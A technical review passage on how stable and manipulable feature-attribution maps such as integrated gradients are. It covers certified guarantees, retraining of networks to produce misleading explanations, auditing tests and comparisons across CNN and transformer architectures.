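The derivation of the limit wrongly assumes that the map $h$ turns furthest when the change is at right angles to it, which gives a cosine of $\|h\|/\sqrt{\|h\|^2+a^2}$. For $\|h\|=1$ and $a=0.6$, this is 0.857. But a change that also shortens $h$ can turn it further. Moving from (1, 0) to (0.64, 0.48) is also a change of length 0.6, and the cosine is only 0.8. The correct limit is $\sqrt{1-a^2/\|h\|^2}$, which Wang and Kong themselves used in 2023. Once $a$ reaches $\|h\|$, there is no guarantee, because a change of that size could reduce $h$ to zero.

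Every cosine limit in the paper's main results for MNIST and ImageNet falls in this range, because the limits lie between 0.17 and 0.64 and the paper's formula gives a value below 0.71 only when $a$ is larger than $\|h\|$. The argument therefore guarantees nothing for these maps. Wang and Kong tested 200,000 attacked images for each MNIST setting and none broke the stated limits, so the tests did not reveal the error.

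The corrected method can certify only very small perturbations, because in high dimensions the overlap between two balls shrinks quickly as their centres move apart. Two balls of radius $r$ share only half their volume once their centres are $0.048r$ apart in MNIST's 784 dimensions, or $0.0035r$ apart for an ImageNet image. Even in the most favourable case, where $\|h\|=M$, a radius of 3.5 guarantees a cosine of 0.9 only for perturbations up to about 0.07 on MNIST and 0.005 on ImageNet. The paper lists at least 0.40 for MNIST, which is more than its own formula allows.

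In the attack tests, smoothing still helped on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, raising the Kendall correlation of attacked IG maps from 0.17 to 0.38, but it lowered the correlation from 0.51 to 0.45 on a network trained with the IG-NORM penalty.

### Certificates for single pixels

A certified overlap of 70% doesn't identify which pixels will stay in the top group. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. They record whether a pixel is in the top $K$% of the map for each noisy copy. If it falls on the same side in more than 75% of all possible noisy copies, it will stay on that side in the majority of them after any perturbation shorter than

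$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.75)\approx 0.67\,\sigma .$$

With $\sigma=0.15$ this is 0.10. The method leaves the remaining pixels unclassified and colours them grey. It uses only the finished maps, so it works with any attribution method.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods. IG computed on the input pixels received almost no certified pixels, and the plain gradient and gradient times input did about as badly. The researchers blame a reliance on the size of the input values, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the plain gradient doesn't multiply by the input. The result also doesn't prove that small perturbations disrupt IG maps, because noise with $\sigma=0.15$ typically shifts each value by tens of steps on the 0–255 scale, much more than the perturbations under test.

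RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did much better on the input pixels. RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes. LRP passes the output back through the network using fixed rules.

The number of noisy copies limits what the method can certify. When Anani and colleagues raised the threshold from 75% to 95%, they could not certify any pixels for any attribution method. With only 100 copies, even a pixel that falls on the same side in every copy cannot be certified at 95%. A pixel that falls on that side exactly 95% of the time would produce the same result with a probability of $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, and the method allows an error probability of only 0.1%.

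The share of certified pixels can also mislead when $K$ is small. In a map of pure noise, each pixel is outside the top 10% nine times out of ten. With enough copies, the method would certify every pixel as unimportant, even though the map is completely unstable.

Other recent guarantees concern different properties. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses "stability" to mean that the prediction stays the same when the model sees more features than the attribution selected. *Verified SHAP* (2026) proves bounds on a network's exact Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order of adding features. These bounds show how accurate the scores are at one input, not how much they change between inputs.

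### How small the certified perturbations are

| Source | Map covered | What it limits | Perturbation length | Networks and data | Noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | Smoothed plain gradient, reduced to 0s and 1s | Loss of top-k overlap | 0.03 | ResNet-50, 64 ImageNet images | 8,192 |
| *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* | IG, plain gradient, gradient times input | Distance and angle, if the map is linear | 0.05–0.1 | Small CNN on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | None |
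| Wang and Kong (2024) | Uniformly smoothed IG | Angle | 0.5–2.0, not proved | Small CNN on MNIST, ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 100,000 |
| Anani and colleagues | 12 smoothed maps, including IG, reduced to 0s and 1s | Each pixel's place in or out of the top $K$% | 0.10–0.22 | Four CNNs and a vision transformer, 100 ImageNet images | 100 |

The table contains no unconditional certificate for ordinary IG.

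The attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues used much larger perturbations. Changing all 150,528 values by 8 on the 0–255 scale gives a perturbation of length 12.2, 55 times the largest radius Anani and colleagues certified and about 400 times the one Levine and colleagues used. Changing each value by 2, which already altered the maps significantly, gives a length of 3.0. Rounding an image's values to whole numbers on the same scale typically moves it by 0.44, twice the largest certified radius.

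More noise gives a larger radius but soon destroys the image. With $\sigma=0.15$, a typical noisy copy is at a distance of 58 from the original, yet the certificate covers only changes of length up to 0.10. To certify changes of length up to 12.2 with the same 75% threshold, $\sigma$ would have to be 18, although pixel values only run from 0 to 1.

### Faithfulness and dishonest suppliers

A certified map can still be uninformative. When Anani and colleagues also computed maps at the last spatial layer of ResNet-18, the plain gradient and a variant called guided backpropagation had very high certification rates, but only because they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image. When the researchers placed four photographs in a square and tested which one the map pointed to, both methods did no better than chance. A faithfulness test did not reveal the problem, since removing the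 certified pixels sharply lowered the network's confidence, probably because the grid of holes disrupted the image.

Reducing each map to 0s and 1s also discards information. A feature that is far more important than the rest gets the same value as one that barely makes the top group.

A certificate also takes the network as given. If a supplier has altered its credit model to hide a reliance on race, a certificate for the model's attribution maps can still be valid, because it proves only that small changes to an application leave the misleading map in place. Anani and colleagues list model manipulation as a separate threat and limit their guarantee to changes in the input. A customer without access to the network must also trust the supplier to compute the certificate honestly.

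## Experiments in which the model itself is altered

A supplier who alters a network's weights can change the attribution map of every image the network receives, whereas attribution attacks perturb one image at a time. The user has no say in the network's training, so their only defence is to choose an attribution method that the supplier has failed to manipulate.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, describe a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race and sex. The developer retrains the model until its attribution maps no longer show those features, rather than fixing it, and then submits it to a regulator. The researchers tested this retraining on a real income dataset, and accuracy stayed essentially the same.

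### False maps on ImageNet

Heo and colleagues retrained three CNNs on ImageNet to produce false attribution maps while still labelling images correctly. Some networks learned to highlight the border of every image. Others learned to swap the maps of two classes, so that the map for "elephant" highlighted a fire engine in the same image. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points.

The retraining targeted either Grad-CAM or LRP, and the researchers did not test IG. The table shows how often the frame manipulation met their chosen threshold for success on 10,000 validation images. They computed all three maps at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels.

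| Network | Method targeted | Grad-CAM fooled | LRP fooled | Plain gradient fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 89.2% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| VGG19 | LRP | 0.8% | 87.5% | 66.8% |
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 97.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50 | LRP | 42.1% | 83.2% | 81.1% |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 81.8% | 0.4% | 92.1% |
| DenseNet121 | LRP | 35.7% | 26.6% | 88.2% |

Retraining a model to fool one attribution method often fooled others too, but unpredictably. Targeting Grad-CAM never fooled the plain gradient on ResNet50, but on DenseNet121 it fooled the plain gradient for 92.1% of images. A user therefore can't assume that an untargeted method is safe.

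The retraining might have changed what the networks use, in which case the new maps could be correct. To check this, Heo and colleagues removed pixels from images in the order given by different maps. The altered DenseNet121 still depended on the pixels that the original map had highlighted. Removing the pixels highlighted by its own new map hurt its predictions less than removing random ones, so the new map was wrong.

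Averaging gradients made manipulation harder. Fooling SmoothGrad convincingly on VGG19 cost about 10% of top-5 accuracy, a loss that a regulator would probably notice.

### Whether integrated gradients resists

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) tested IG in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, where "fairwashing" means giving an unfair model explanations that make it look fair. They retrained small CNNs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and the larger VGG16 on CIFAR-10, so that every heatmap would show the number 42. This worked for IG, the plain gradient, gradient times input and LRP. In the example heatmaps, a single altered network per dataset produced the 42 for all of the first three methods.

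They put the change in accuracy at about 0.2% but report larger losses on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 92.47% to 91.62% for the network altered to fool IG and to 91.53% for the one altered to fool gradient times input. On the two simpler datasets, fooling IG lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Training that targets only the plain gradient can also change IG. In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) penalised a model's gradient for one sensitive feature, such as gender, on tables of personal data. All six attribution methods they tested then ranked the feature much lower. On one dataset, IG placed gender among the five most important features for about 4,500 people before retraining and for about five people afterwards.

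However, altering the models also lowered their average test accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points across the datasets and features, and changed between 7% and 20% of their predictions. Some of the drop in attribution may therefore reflect a real decrease in their reliance on the sensitive feature. But the altered models were more accurate than models trained with that feature held constant, which suggests that they still used it.

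IG resisted manipulation much better in an experiment on text. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, combined a language model with a small second network that had large, misleading gradients but hardly affected the output. For sentiment classification, the share of sentences whose first word got the highest score rose from 8.3% to 99.5% with the plain gradient and from 7.9% to 98.3% with SmoothGrad, but only from 2.2% to 2.8% with IG. In another test, IG still revealed a classifier's reliance on gendered pronouns when the other two methods no longer did.

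Completeness explains this better than implementation invariance, which Wang, Tuyls and colleagues credit. Implementation invariance is the axiom that networks with identical outputs get identical attributions. The plain gradient satisfies it too, so it can't be the whole reason. Under completeness, the second network's IG scores must add up to almost zero, however steep its gradients are, because its output barely changes between the baseline and the input. Averaging similarly cancelled a steep but shallow wave in the earlier ripple example.

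That protection is limited: when the researchers also shrank the original model's gradients, IG ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of the sentences. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the figure was only 5.6%.

### Gradients that the data do not determine

Anders and colleagues explain why a network can keep its predictions while its maps change. Real images fill only a thin region of the space of possible inputs. A random grid of pixels almost never looks like a shirt, and the small changes that turn one shirt into another involve far fewer directions than there are pixels. Training and testing on real images determine how the output changes within this region, but not how it changes in directions that leave it. A trainer can therefore choose the gradients in those directions freely, changing the maps while keeping the predictions on real images.

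Their example is a bank whose loan model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. Suppose the application form also asks for tax paid, which is always 40% of income. Then 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every real applicant, so adding any multiple of it to the model leaves every decision unchanged. But the addition changes the gradients for income and tax, and a large multiple makes gender look negligible by comparison.

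For images, the argument becomes a theorem. Let $D$ be the number of input values and $d$ the number of directions along the data. With scores scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, some network makes the same predictions on all the data and has a map $h$ that nearly matches any chosen target $h^t$:

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(h_i-h^t_i\big)^2\le\frac{d}{D}.$$

Anders and colleagues use 30 directions to approximate the data around each 784-pixel Fashion-MNIST image, which gives a limit of 0.038. Two unrelated maps with scores spread evenly over the range would differ by about 0.167.

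The theorem shows that such a network exists but does not guarantee that training will find it. It covers the plain gradient, gradient times input and one version of LRP. For IG, the theory covers only logistic regression with data on a flat surface, where IG with a zero baseline equals gradient times input. The evidence that a trainer can manipulate IG in deep networks comes from the experiments.

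### What this means for the path

A dishonest trainer can manipulate IG attributions by changing how the network behaves along IG's path, which isn't possible with the plain gradient because it has no path. With a black baseline, most of the path consists of dimmed copies of the image, which may be unlike anything in the data. Accuracy on real images does little to constrain how the network behaves on these copies.

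Suppose real inputs have two features that vary independently, both close to 1, and an honest model computes $f=x_1$. A dishonest model could compute $x_2$ for dim inputs and switch gradually to $x_1$ before the inputs become realistic. If the switch takes place between 80% and 90% of the way from zero to (1, 1), the attributions at (1, 1) are:

| Model | Prediction | Plain gradient | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
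| Honest | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dishonest | 1 | (1, 0) | (0.15, 0.85) |

The two models agree on all realistic inputs, and completeness holds for both. The plain gradient is correct because the data vary in both directions around (1, 1), which determines the gradient there. IG is wrong because it includes gradients from inputs on which nobody has checked the model. IG can therefore resist manipulation that relies on steep local gradients but fail when the trainer controls the function along the path. The experiments by Anders and colleagues don't separate this effect from changes to the gradient at the image itself.

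The 2024 paper *Manifold Integrated Gradients* replaces the straight line from baseline to input with a path that follows the data. The method is meant to protect against perturbed inputs, but it could also limit how freely a trainer can alter the model's behaviour along the path. For that, the baseline would also have to resemble real data, which a black image usually doesn't. Even then, the trainer could shift credit between redundant features such as income and tax.

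### Projecting the gradient onto the data

Anders and colleagues remove that freedom by discarding the part of the gradient that points away from the data. In the loan example, the unmanipulated model's gradient of (0.9, 0.1, 0) for gender, income and tax becomes about (0.90, 0.09, 0.03). Every manipulated gradient becomes the same vector, because the term added by the manipulation lies entirely in the discarded part. Gender is again clearly the most important feature. The drawback is that tax gets some credit even in the unmanipulated model, which ignores it.

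For images, the researchers first had to estimate which directions lie along the data. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they fitted a flat surface to each image and its nearest neighbours. CIFAR-10 images were too far apart for this, so the researchers trained autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct images. The training took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they expect ImageNet to be difficult and to take a lot of computation.

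After projection, the maps of the original and altered networks looked similar. The researchers then retrained networks to manipulate the projected maps directly, and these maps were considerably harder to change than ordinary ones. The second test is stronger because a dishonest supplier may know which method the user will choose.

The remedy is less reliable for IG. Ideally, one would project each gradient using the data near its point on the path, but many of these points have no realistic data nearby. Anders and colleagues instead use the final image's projection at every point, which they found worked better in practice. This wouldn't help in the two-feature example, because the data there vary in both directions. The projection therefore removes nothing, and IG stays at (0.15, 0.85).

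### A test with known answers

In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) tested manipulation on two image datasets where they knew which pixels mattered. In Hard MNIST, each image had a digit among smaller digits and noise. In the other dataset, they added a faint patch of noise to every chest X-ray labelled "normal". The network relied on the patch so completely that moving it to the pneumonia images cut accuracy from 100% to 0%.

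In one experiment, networks were trained so that their input gradients highlighted the top left corner of every image, with no loss of accuracy. The table gives the overlap between the highest-scored pixels and the correct region, where 1 is a perfect match. FullGrad combines input gradients with contributions from the bias terms.

| Method | Hard MNIST, ordinary | Hard MNIST, manipulated | X-ray, ordinary | X-ray, manipulated |
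|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.117 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.158 | 0.045 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.040 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.004 |
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.454 | 0.821 | 0.631 |

The manipulation targeted only the plain gradient, yet Bhalla and colleagues describe the SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps as entirely uninterpretable afterwards. On Hard MNIST, SmoothGrad was only partly damaged by this measure, since its overlap was still higher than the plain gradient's had been before the manipulation. The X-ray figures are weak evidence about either method, because both had almost no overlap before the manipulation. The experiments did not include IG.

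The large loss of accuracy that Heo and colleagues reported does not necessarily contradict the SmoothGrad result. They wanted the map to show a chosen pattern on a task with 1,000 classes, which is harder than spoiling the map on a simpler task.

Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET), by Bhalla and colleagues, fared best. It looks for the smallest part of each image that preserves the network's output, and retrains the network so that covering the rest has little effect on that output. Its overlap hardly changed on Hard MNIST but fell by almost a quarter on the X-rays.

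DiET needs access to the network and its training data, and the map it produces explains the retrained network. For the manipulated models, the retrained and supplied networks gave the same label to at least 97% of images. The two may still use different features, since a fairwashed network can also match the original's labels on nearly every image.

### Why the trainer has to be honest

*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) found that adversarial training aligned gradients more closely with the data on every task tested. However, anyone who can add a training penalty to stabilise attribution maps can also add one to falsify them. Heo and colleagues made the attribution maps of an adversarially trained ResNet50 highlight a chosen region while continuing the adversarial training, and the model's predictions stayed as robust as before.

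Stability scores won't detect that a network has been manipulated to produce maps highlighting the frame of every picture, because those maps hardly change. A regulator who demanded stable maps without testing their faithfulness could prefer the manipulated network.

### What an outside checker could test

Predictions and explanations alone are rarely enough to check whether the explanations are accurate. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study a checker who sees only a sample of inputs with their predictions and local explanations. Each explanation is a simple rule that should match the model within some region around the input. To test the rule, the checker needs other inputs from that region, so the required sample size grows roughly in inverse proportion to the region's share of the data.

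These regions can be tiny. In one example with $d$ features, an explanation that uses a linear rule either mislabels at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data. With 11 features, that limit is one input in 59,049. IG doesn't fully fit this framework, because its scores describe a path instead of a region, but the checker would have the same difficulty seeing what happens between the sampled inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model.

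A checker who can choose the inputs can do more:

- **Remove the highlighted features.** If this affects the prediction less than removing random ones, the map is suspect. The false maps on DenseNet121 failed this test.
- **Change the sensitive feature.** Dimanov and colleagues plotted the average prediction against features such as gender, and the plots showed how the altered models responded to them.
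- **Compare outcomes between groups.** This requires no attribution map. It can also reveal unfairness in a model that ignores the sensitive feature but uses others that stand in for it.

The first two tests can create unrealistic inputs, and a dishonest developer can train the model to behave differently on them. Attacks on LIME and SHAP, two methods that explain a model by perturbing its inputs, exploit this weakness. Tests on realistic inputs, such as pairs of similar applicants of different genders, are harder to evade.

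A checker who has the model's weights can also compute the maps independently. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues recommend using several methods that differ as much as possible, since they don't know whether one model could fool them all. They also considered retraining the model slightly to remove a manipulation, but a change in the map wouldn't prove there had been one, because the retraining might have changed which features the model uses.

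*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated an attack on LIME and SHAP, and its metric, AXE, always scored the correct explanation above the false ones. But no check of this kind can work in every case. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes a proof that under natural conditions there are always datasets and models for which an explanation method can't distinguish a fair model from an unfair one.

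## Comparisons across model architectures

Even when nobody has tampered with a network, the stability of its attribution maps depends on what kind of network it is. When researchers measure IG on different architectures, its stability can differ by a factor of two or more. The arrangement of the layers cannot cause these differences in itself, because IG satisfies implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same outputs everywhere get the same IG maps. For example, one can rewrite any CNN as a fully connected network by copying each filter's weights into a large table, once per position, and filling the rest with zeros. The rewritten network's IG maps are identical to the CNN's and therefore equally stable.

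This is because different architectures compute different functions. Two networks trained on the same photographs may agree on nearly every label, but their outputs can vary differently around and between those photographs. The architecture and the training procedure together determine which function the network learns, and so how quickly its gradient changes direction. Occasionally the architecture alone determines how two attribution methods relate, as when leaving out bias terms makes IG equal to gradient times input.

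Grad-CAM and attention maps also use the network's internal layers, so the architecture can affect them directly. Results about those maps may not hold for integrated gradients.

### Eight networks under one protocol

The broadest comparison is the August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues. They applied 13 attribution methods to eight pretrained networks, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs throughout. For each photograph they took the largest change in the map among three random perturbations, then averaged these maxima. The networks were:

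- **ResNet-50**, a CNN.
- **ViT-B/16**, the plain vision transformer, in which every patch can attend to every other.
- **Swin-B**, which restricts attention to small windows.
- **PVT-v2**, which lets each patch attend to a shrunken copy of the image.
- **MaxViT-S**, which alternates local blocks with a sparse grid across the whole image.
- **MobileViT-v2**, a hybrid of convolutions and attention.
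- **EfficientViT-B1 and B2**, two sizes of a design that replaces the softmax in attention with a cheaper linear formula.

The table gives the average max-sensitivity of four methods, where lower is steadier.

| Network | Plain gradient | Gradient times input | IG | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.69 | 3.29 | 1.11 | 0.70 |
| Swin-B | 1.24 | 1.39 | 1.11 | 0.64 |
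| PVT-v2 | 0.89 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 0.25 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.21 | 0.50 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 1.06 | 1.75 | 0.30 |

IG is steadier than the plain gradient on only two of the eight networks, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, and the Swin-B difference is small. This conflicts with the early attack tests by Ghorbani and colleagues, in which IG was steadier than the plain gradient on two CNNs.

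The column for gradient times input helps explain why. Multiplying the gradient by the input makes the map less stable on all eight networks. Averaging along the path then makes it more stable on all but PVT-v2 and EfficientViT-B2. On ResNet-50 the averaging barely reduces the instability (0.91 to 0.89), while on ViT-B/16 it removes two thirds of it (3.29 to 1.11). So averaging usually helps, but on most of these networks it doesn't offset the instability that the multiplication adds.

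SmoothGrad is steadier than IG on every network, by a factor of 1.6 to 5.8. Myana and colleagues also found it steadier on all six of their networks when measured by max-sensitivity. When measured by relative input stability, SmoothGrad was steadier on all three transformers and on EfficientNet, but IG was steadier on ResNet101 and, narrowly, on MobileNetV4.

SmoothGrad's maps are also more informative than IG's on one test, but not on another. Nishankar and colleagues checked whether the highest-scored pixel fell inside a box around the object, and SmoothGrad did better than IG on all eight networks. On ViT-B/16, the pixel fell inside the box 64% of the time for IG and 65% for the plain gradient, compared with about 61% for a random pixel. IG's large gain in stability on that network therefore didn't make it better at locating the object. But when Myana and colleagues revealed or deleted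 pixels in order of their scores, the model's confidence tracked IG's order better than SmoothGrad's on all six networks.

### How firm the benchmark's rankings are

Nishankar and colleagues ran a formal test on all the methods that work on every network. With 11 methods and only eight networks, the average ranks of two methods must differ by at least 5.34 for the difference to be significant. For stability, SmoothGrad's average rank works out at 2.6 and IG's at 6.9, so the gap of 4.3 is too small. The only differences in stability they treat as significant are between RISE and two of the least stable methods.

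That threshold is strict because the test covers every pair of methods at once. For SmoothGrad and IG alone, eight wins out of eight would happen once in 256 tries if the two were equally good. The plain gradient's six wins over IG are much weaker evidence, since a split at least that uneven would occur 29% of the time by chance. The eight networks also aren't fully independent, because two belong to the same family.

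A few outliers can distort an average over images. IG's average on EfficientViT-B2 is 0.83 higher than on EfficientViT-B1. With 1,000 images, a single map with a score of about 830 could produce that difference. To check for outliers, Nishankar and colleagues reran Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ on 100 images and reported medians. For Grad-CAM++ on EfficientViT-B1, the median was 0.71, but the average was 276, and one image accounted for almost all of it. The rerun left out IG and the plain gradient, so it is unclear whether the large averages for those two methods come from many images or a few.

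Nishankar and colleagues describe rescaling every map to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it. Two such maps of 224 by 224 pixels can be at most 224 apart, or 388 if the three colours have separate scores. Yet the rerun, which they say follows the same protocol, includes max-sensitivity values of 523 and about 23,000. These can't be plain distances between rescaled maps, so the calculation must involve some further step. Since max-sensitivity depends so strongly on scale, small differences between methods deserve little weight.

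Implementation details also affect the results. Grad-CAM's average on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in the main run but 0.27 in the rerun, which used different code and handled the chosen layer differently. That sevenfold change is larger than any difference in the table between IG and the plain gradient.

The benchmark used one random seed, and its three perturbations per image give only a loose lower bound on the worst case. The networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, and Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of architecture from that of size. For IG, the widest gap between related networks is 0.83, between the two EfficientViT models. The scores of the other six networks all lie within 0.35 of one another. Both EfficientViT models use the same attention formula, so linear attention can't by itself explain the poor result on the larger one.

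### CNN against transformer is the wrong division

Ranking the 11 methods by max-sensitivity gives nearly the same order on ResNet-50 as on MobileViT-v2 (rank correlation 0.95) and PVT-v2, a transformer (0.93), but not ViT-B/16 (−0.14). Stability on ResNet-50 is therefore a good basis for choosing a method for PVT-v2, but not for ViT-B/16.

An attribution method that is stable on one architecture can be unstable on another. Grad-CAM++ is the most stable of the 11 methods on ResNet-50, with a score of 0.19, but the least stable on ViT-B/16, with 17.18. On Swin-B it scores 0.21, nearly as stable as on ResNet-50.

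Nishankar and colleagues trace this to the method's formula. Grad-CAM++ weights each position in a layer by a ratio of the form

$$\alpha=\frac{a}{2a+b},$$

where $a$ is a second derivative of the class score and $b$ a sum that contains third derivatives. If $a=1$ and $b=0$, the weight is 0.5. If $b=-1.9$, the weight is 10, and if $b=-2.1$, it is −10. A small change in $b$ can thus reverse a large weight. When every patch attends to every other, many terms with different signs contribute to $b$, so it can come close to cancelling $2a$. With attention restricted to windows, fewer terms contribute.

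The rerun fits this account. On ViT-B/16, the median for Grad-CAM++ was 2.03 but one image reached 523, while on Swin-B no image exceeded 0.6. The evidence is indirect, though, because it comes from the pattern across architectures, not from measurements of the denominator. IG has no such ratio, so it can't fail this way.

An older study had already found that the answer depends on how one disturbs the image. Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022), in *The Weighting Game*, turned photographs into short videos with a slow zoom and compared the maps of consecutive frames. They also cropped and enlarged photographs, then compared each new map with the matching part of the old one. These are the average rank correlations for Grad-CAM:

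| Network | Consecutive frames | Crop and enlarge |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| VGG16 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Swin-T | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The plain transformer's attributions were as stable as the CNNs' from frame to frame but clearly less stable after a crop. This may be because cropping moves the object relative to the fixed grid of patches, though the experiment didn't test this. Raatikainen and Rahtu, who didn't test IG, suggest instead that transformers gather information from smaller areas of the image.

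### Attacks on vision transformers

Mehrpanah and colleagues tested IG on transformers using both random perturbations and damaging ones found by search. They trained ViT-B/16 from scratch on Imagenette, as they had done with ResNet-50, and again scored how much the maps changed direction on a scale from 0 to 2. The ordinary transformer used ReLU instead of its usual activation function, GELU, which is similar to ReLU but smooth.

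| Training of ViT-B/16 | Accuracy | Plain gradient, search | Plain gradient, random | IG, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67% | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Large learning rate | 73% | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 74% | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Adversarial training | 68% | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 66% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| GELU from the start | 63% | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
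| GELU swapped in afterwards | 59% | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Every remedy made the plain gradient more stable on the transformer, but it was already fairly stable. Its score of 0.11 without a remedy corresponds to a turn of about 6°, compared with about 36° on the ordinary ResNet-50, and the best remedy reduced the turn to about 3°. IG was even more stable on the ordinary transformer, scoring 0.04 under the search, and random perturbations hardly changed it.

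On this network, the search turned the plain gradient further than random perturbations did in every row, which it did not do on ResNet-50. The search found at least some harmful directions here, which makes this network's figures more credible, though they are still lower bounds.

On ViT-B/16, the results from the attacks by Mehrpanah and colleagues agree with those from the eight-network benchmark. In both studies, multiplying the gradient by the input didn't make it noticeably steadier, but then averaging along the path made it much steadier. In the attacks, the score fell from 0.11 for the plain gradient to 0.10 for gradient times input and 0.04 for IG. The studies agree despite using different training, different measures and probably different activation functions, so the evidence for IG's averaging is strongest on this network.

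The studies seem to disagree on ResNet-50. IG appeared far steadier than the plain gradient under the search, but did slightly worse than it in the benchmark. Averaging can explain very little of IG's lead in the search, because gradient times input, which does no averaging, scored 0.12 there, close to IG's 0.10. The search also missed the worst perturbations for gradient times input, as it had for IG, since random perturbations changed its map by 0.25, more than the search did. Under random perturbations, IG's lead over the plain gradient nearly disappears, which is much closer to the benchmark's result.

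Transformers aren't steadier in general. Mehrpanah and colleagues also trained smaller networks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, a photograph collection with few training images. These are the search results after ordinary training:

| Dataset | CNN | Plain gradient | IG | Transformer | Plain gradient | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | ResNet-50 | 0.61 | 0.10 | ViT-B/16 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.35 | 0.11 | ViT-Tiny | 0.29 | 0.10 |
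| STL-10 | ResNet-34 | 0.27 | 0.15 | ViT-Tiny | 0.69 | 0.39 |

The transformer is far steadier on Imagenette, about equal on CIFAR-10 and far less steady on STL-10. Mehrpanah and colleagues report that transformers didn't train reliably on so few images. Comparing the architectures on any one of these datasets alone would have been misleading.

### Why steadier gradients need not mean steadier attention maps

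Many people explain transformers with attention maps, which show how much each patch drew on every other. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that lower input curvature often doesn't help with these maps. Their argument doesn't apply to IG, which uses the gradient of the output instead of attention maps.

In a standard transformer, a softmax turns the raw matching scores between patches into positive weights that add up to 1. The entropy of these weights,

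$$-\sum_i a_i\ln a_i,$$

measures how evenly they are spread and falls to zero when one patch gets all the weight.

When a map's weights are spread almost evenly, it can't change much without lowering its entropy. Suppose four patches have weights of (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), which give an entropy of 1.33. If the large weight moves to another patch, the map changes by a distance of 0.28. With weights of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the entropy is 0.94 and the same move changes the map by 0.85. At the maximum entropy of 1.39, all weights are equal, so any change to the map lowers its entropy.

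Mehrpanah and colleagues turn this into a proposition. As the lowest entropy a layer can reach falls, the set of possible attention maps grows, and so does the largest distance between two of them. They combine this with earlier work showing that this minimum falls as the weight matrices that compare patches grow. In their experiments, larger learning rates went with lower entropy. The same change that steadies the gradient can therefore let attention maps vary more.

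The proposition considers every attention map with entropy above the floor, including maps that no small change to the image could produce. A low floor therefore allows unstable attention but does not prove that it occurs.

To test the role of the softmax, the researchers replaced it with kernelised attention. This applies a function, here GELU, to the two vectors being compared and multiplies the results, without forcing the weights to add up to 1. The table gives the attack scores for five ways of making an attention map from ViT-B/16 on Imagenette:

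| Attention map | Softmax, ordinary | Softmax, large learning rate | Kernelised, ordinary | Kernelised, large learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Average over layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Flow | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Weighted by gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

Attention flow, like rollout, traces attention from layer to layer. With softmax, the large learning rate made four of the five maps less stable and left the fifth unchanged. With kernelised attention, it made three more stable, left one unchanged and made one less stable. This supports the idea that normalisation hinders the stabilising effect of a large learning rate.

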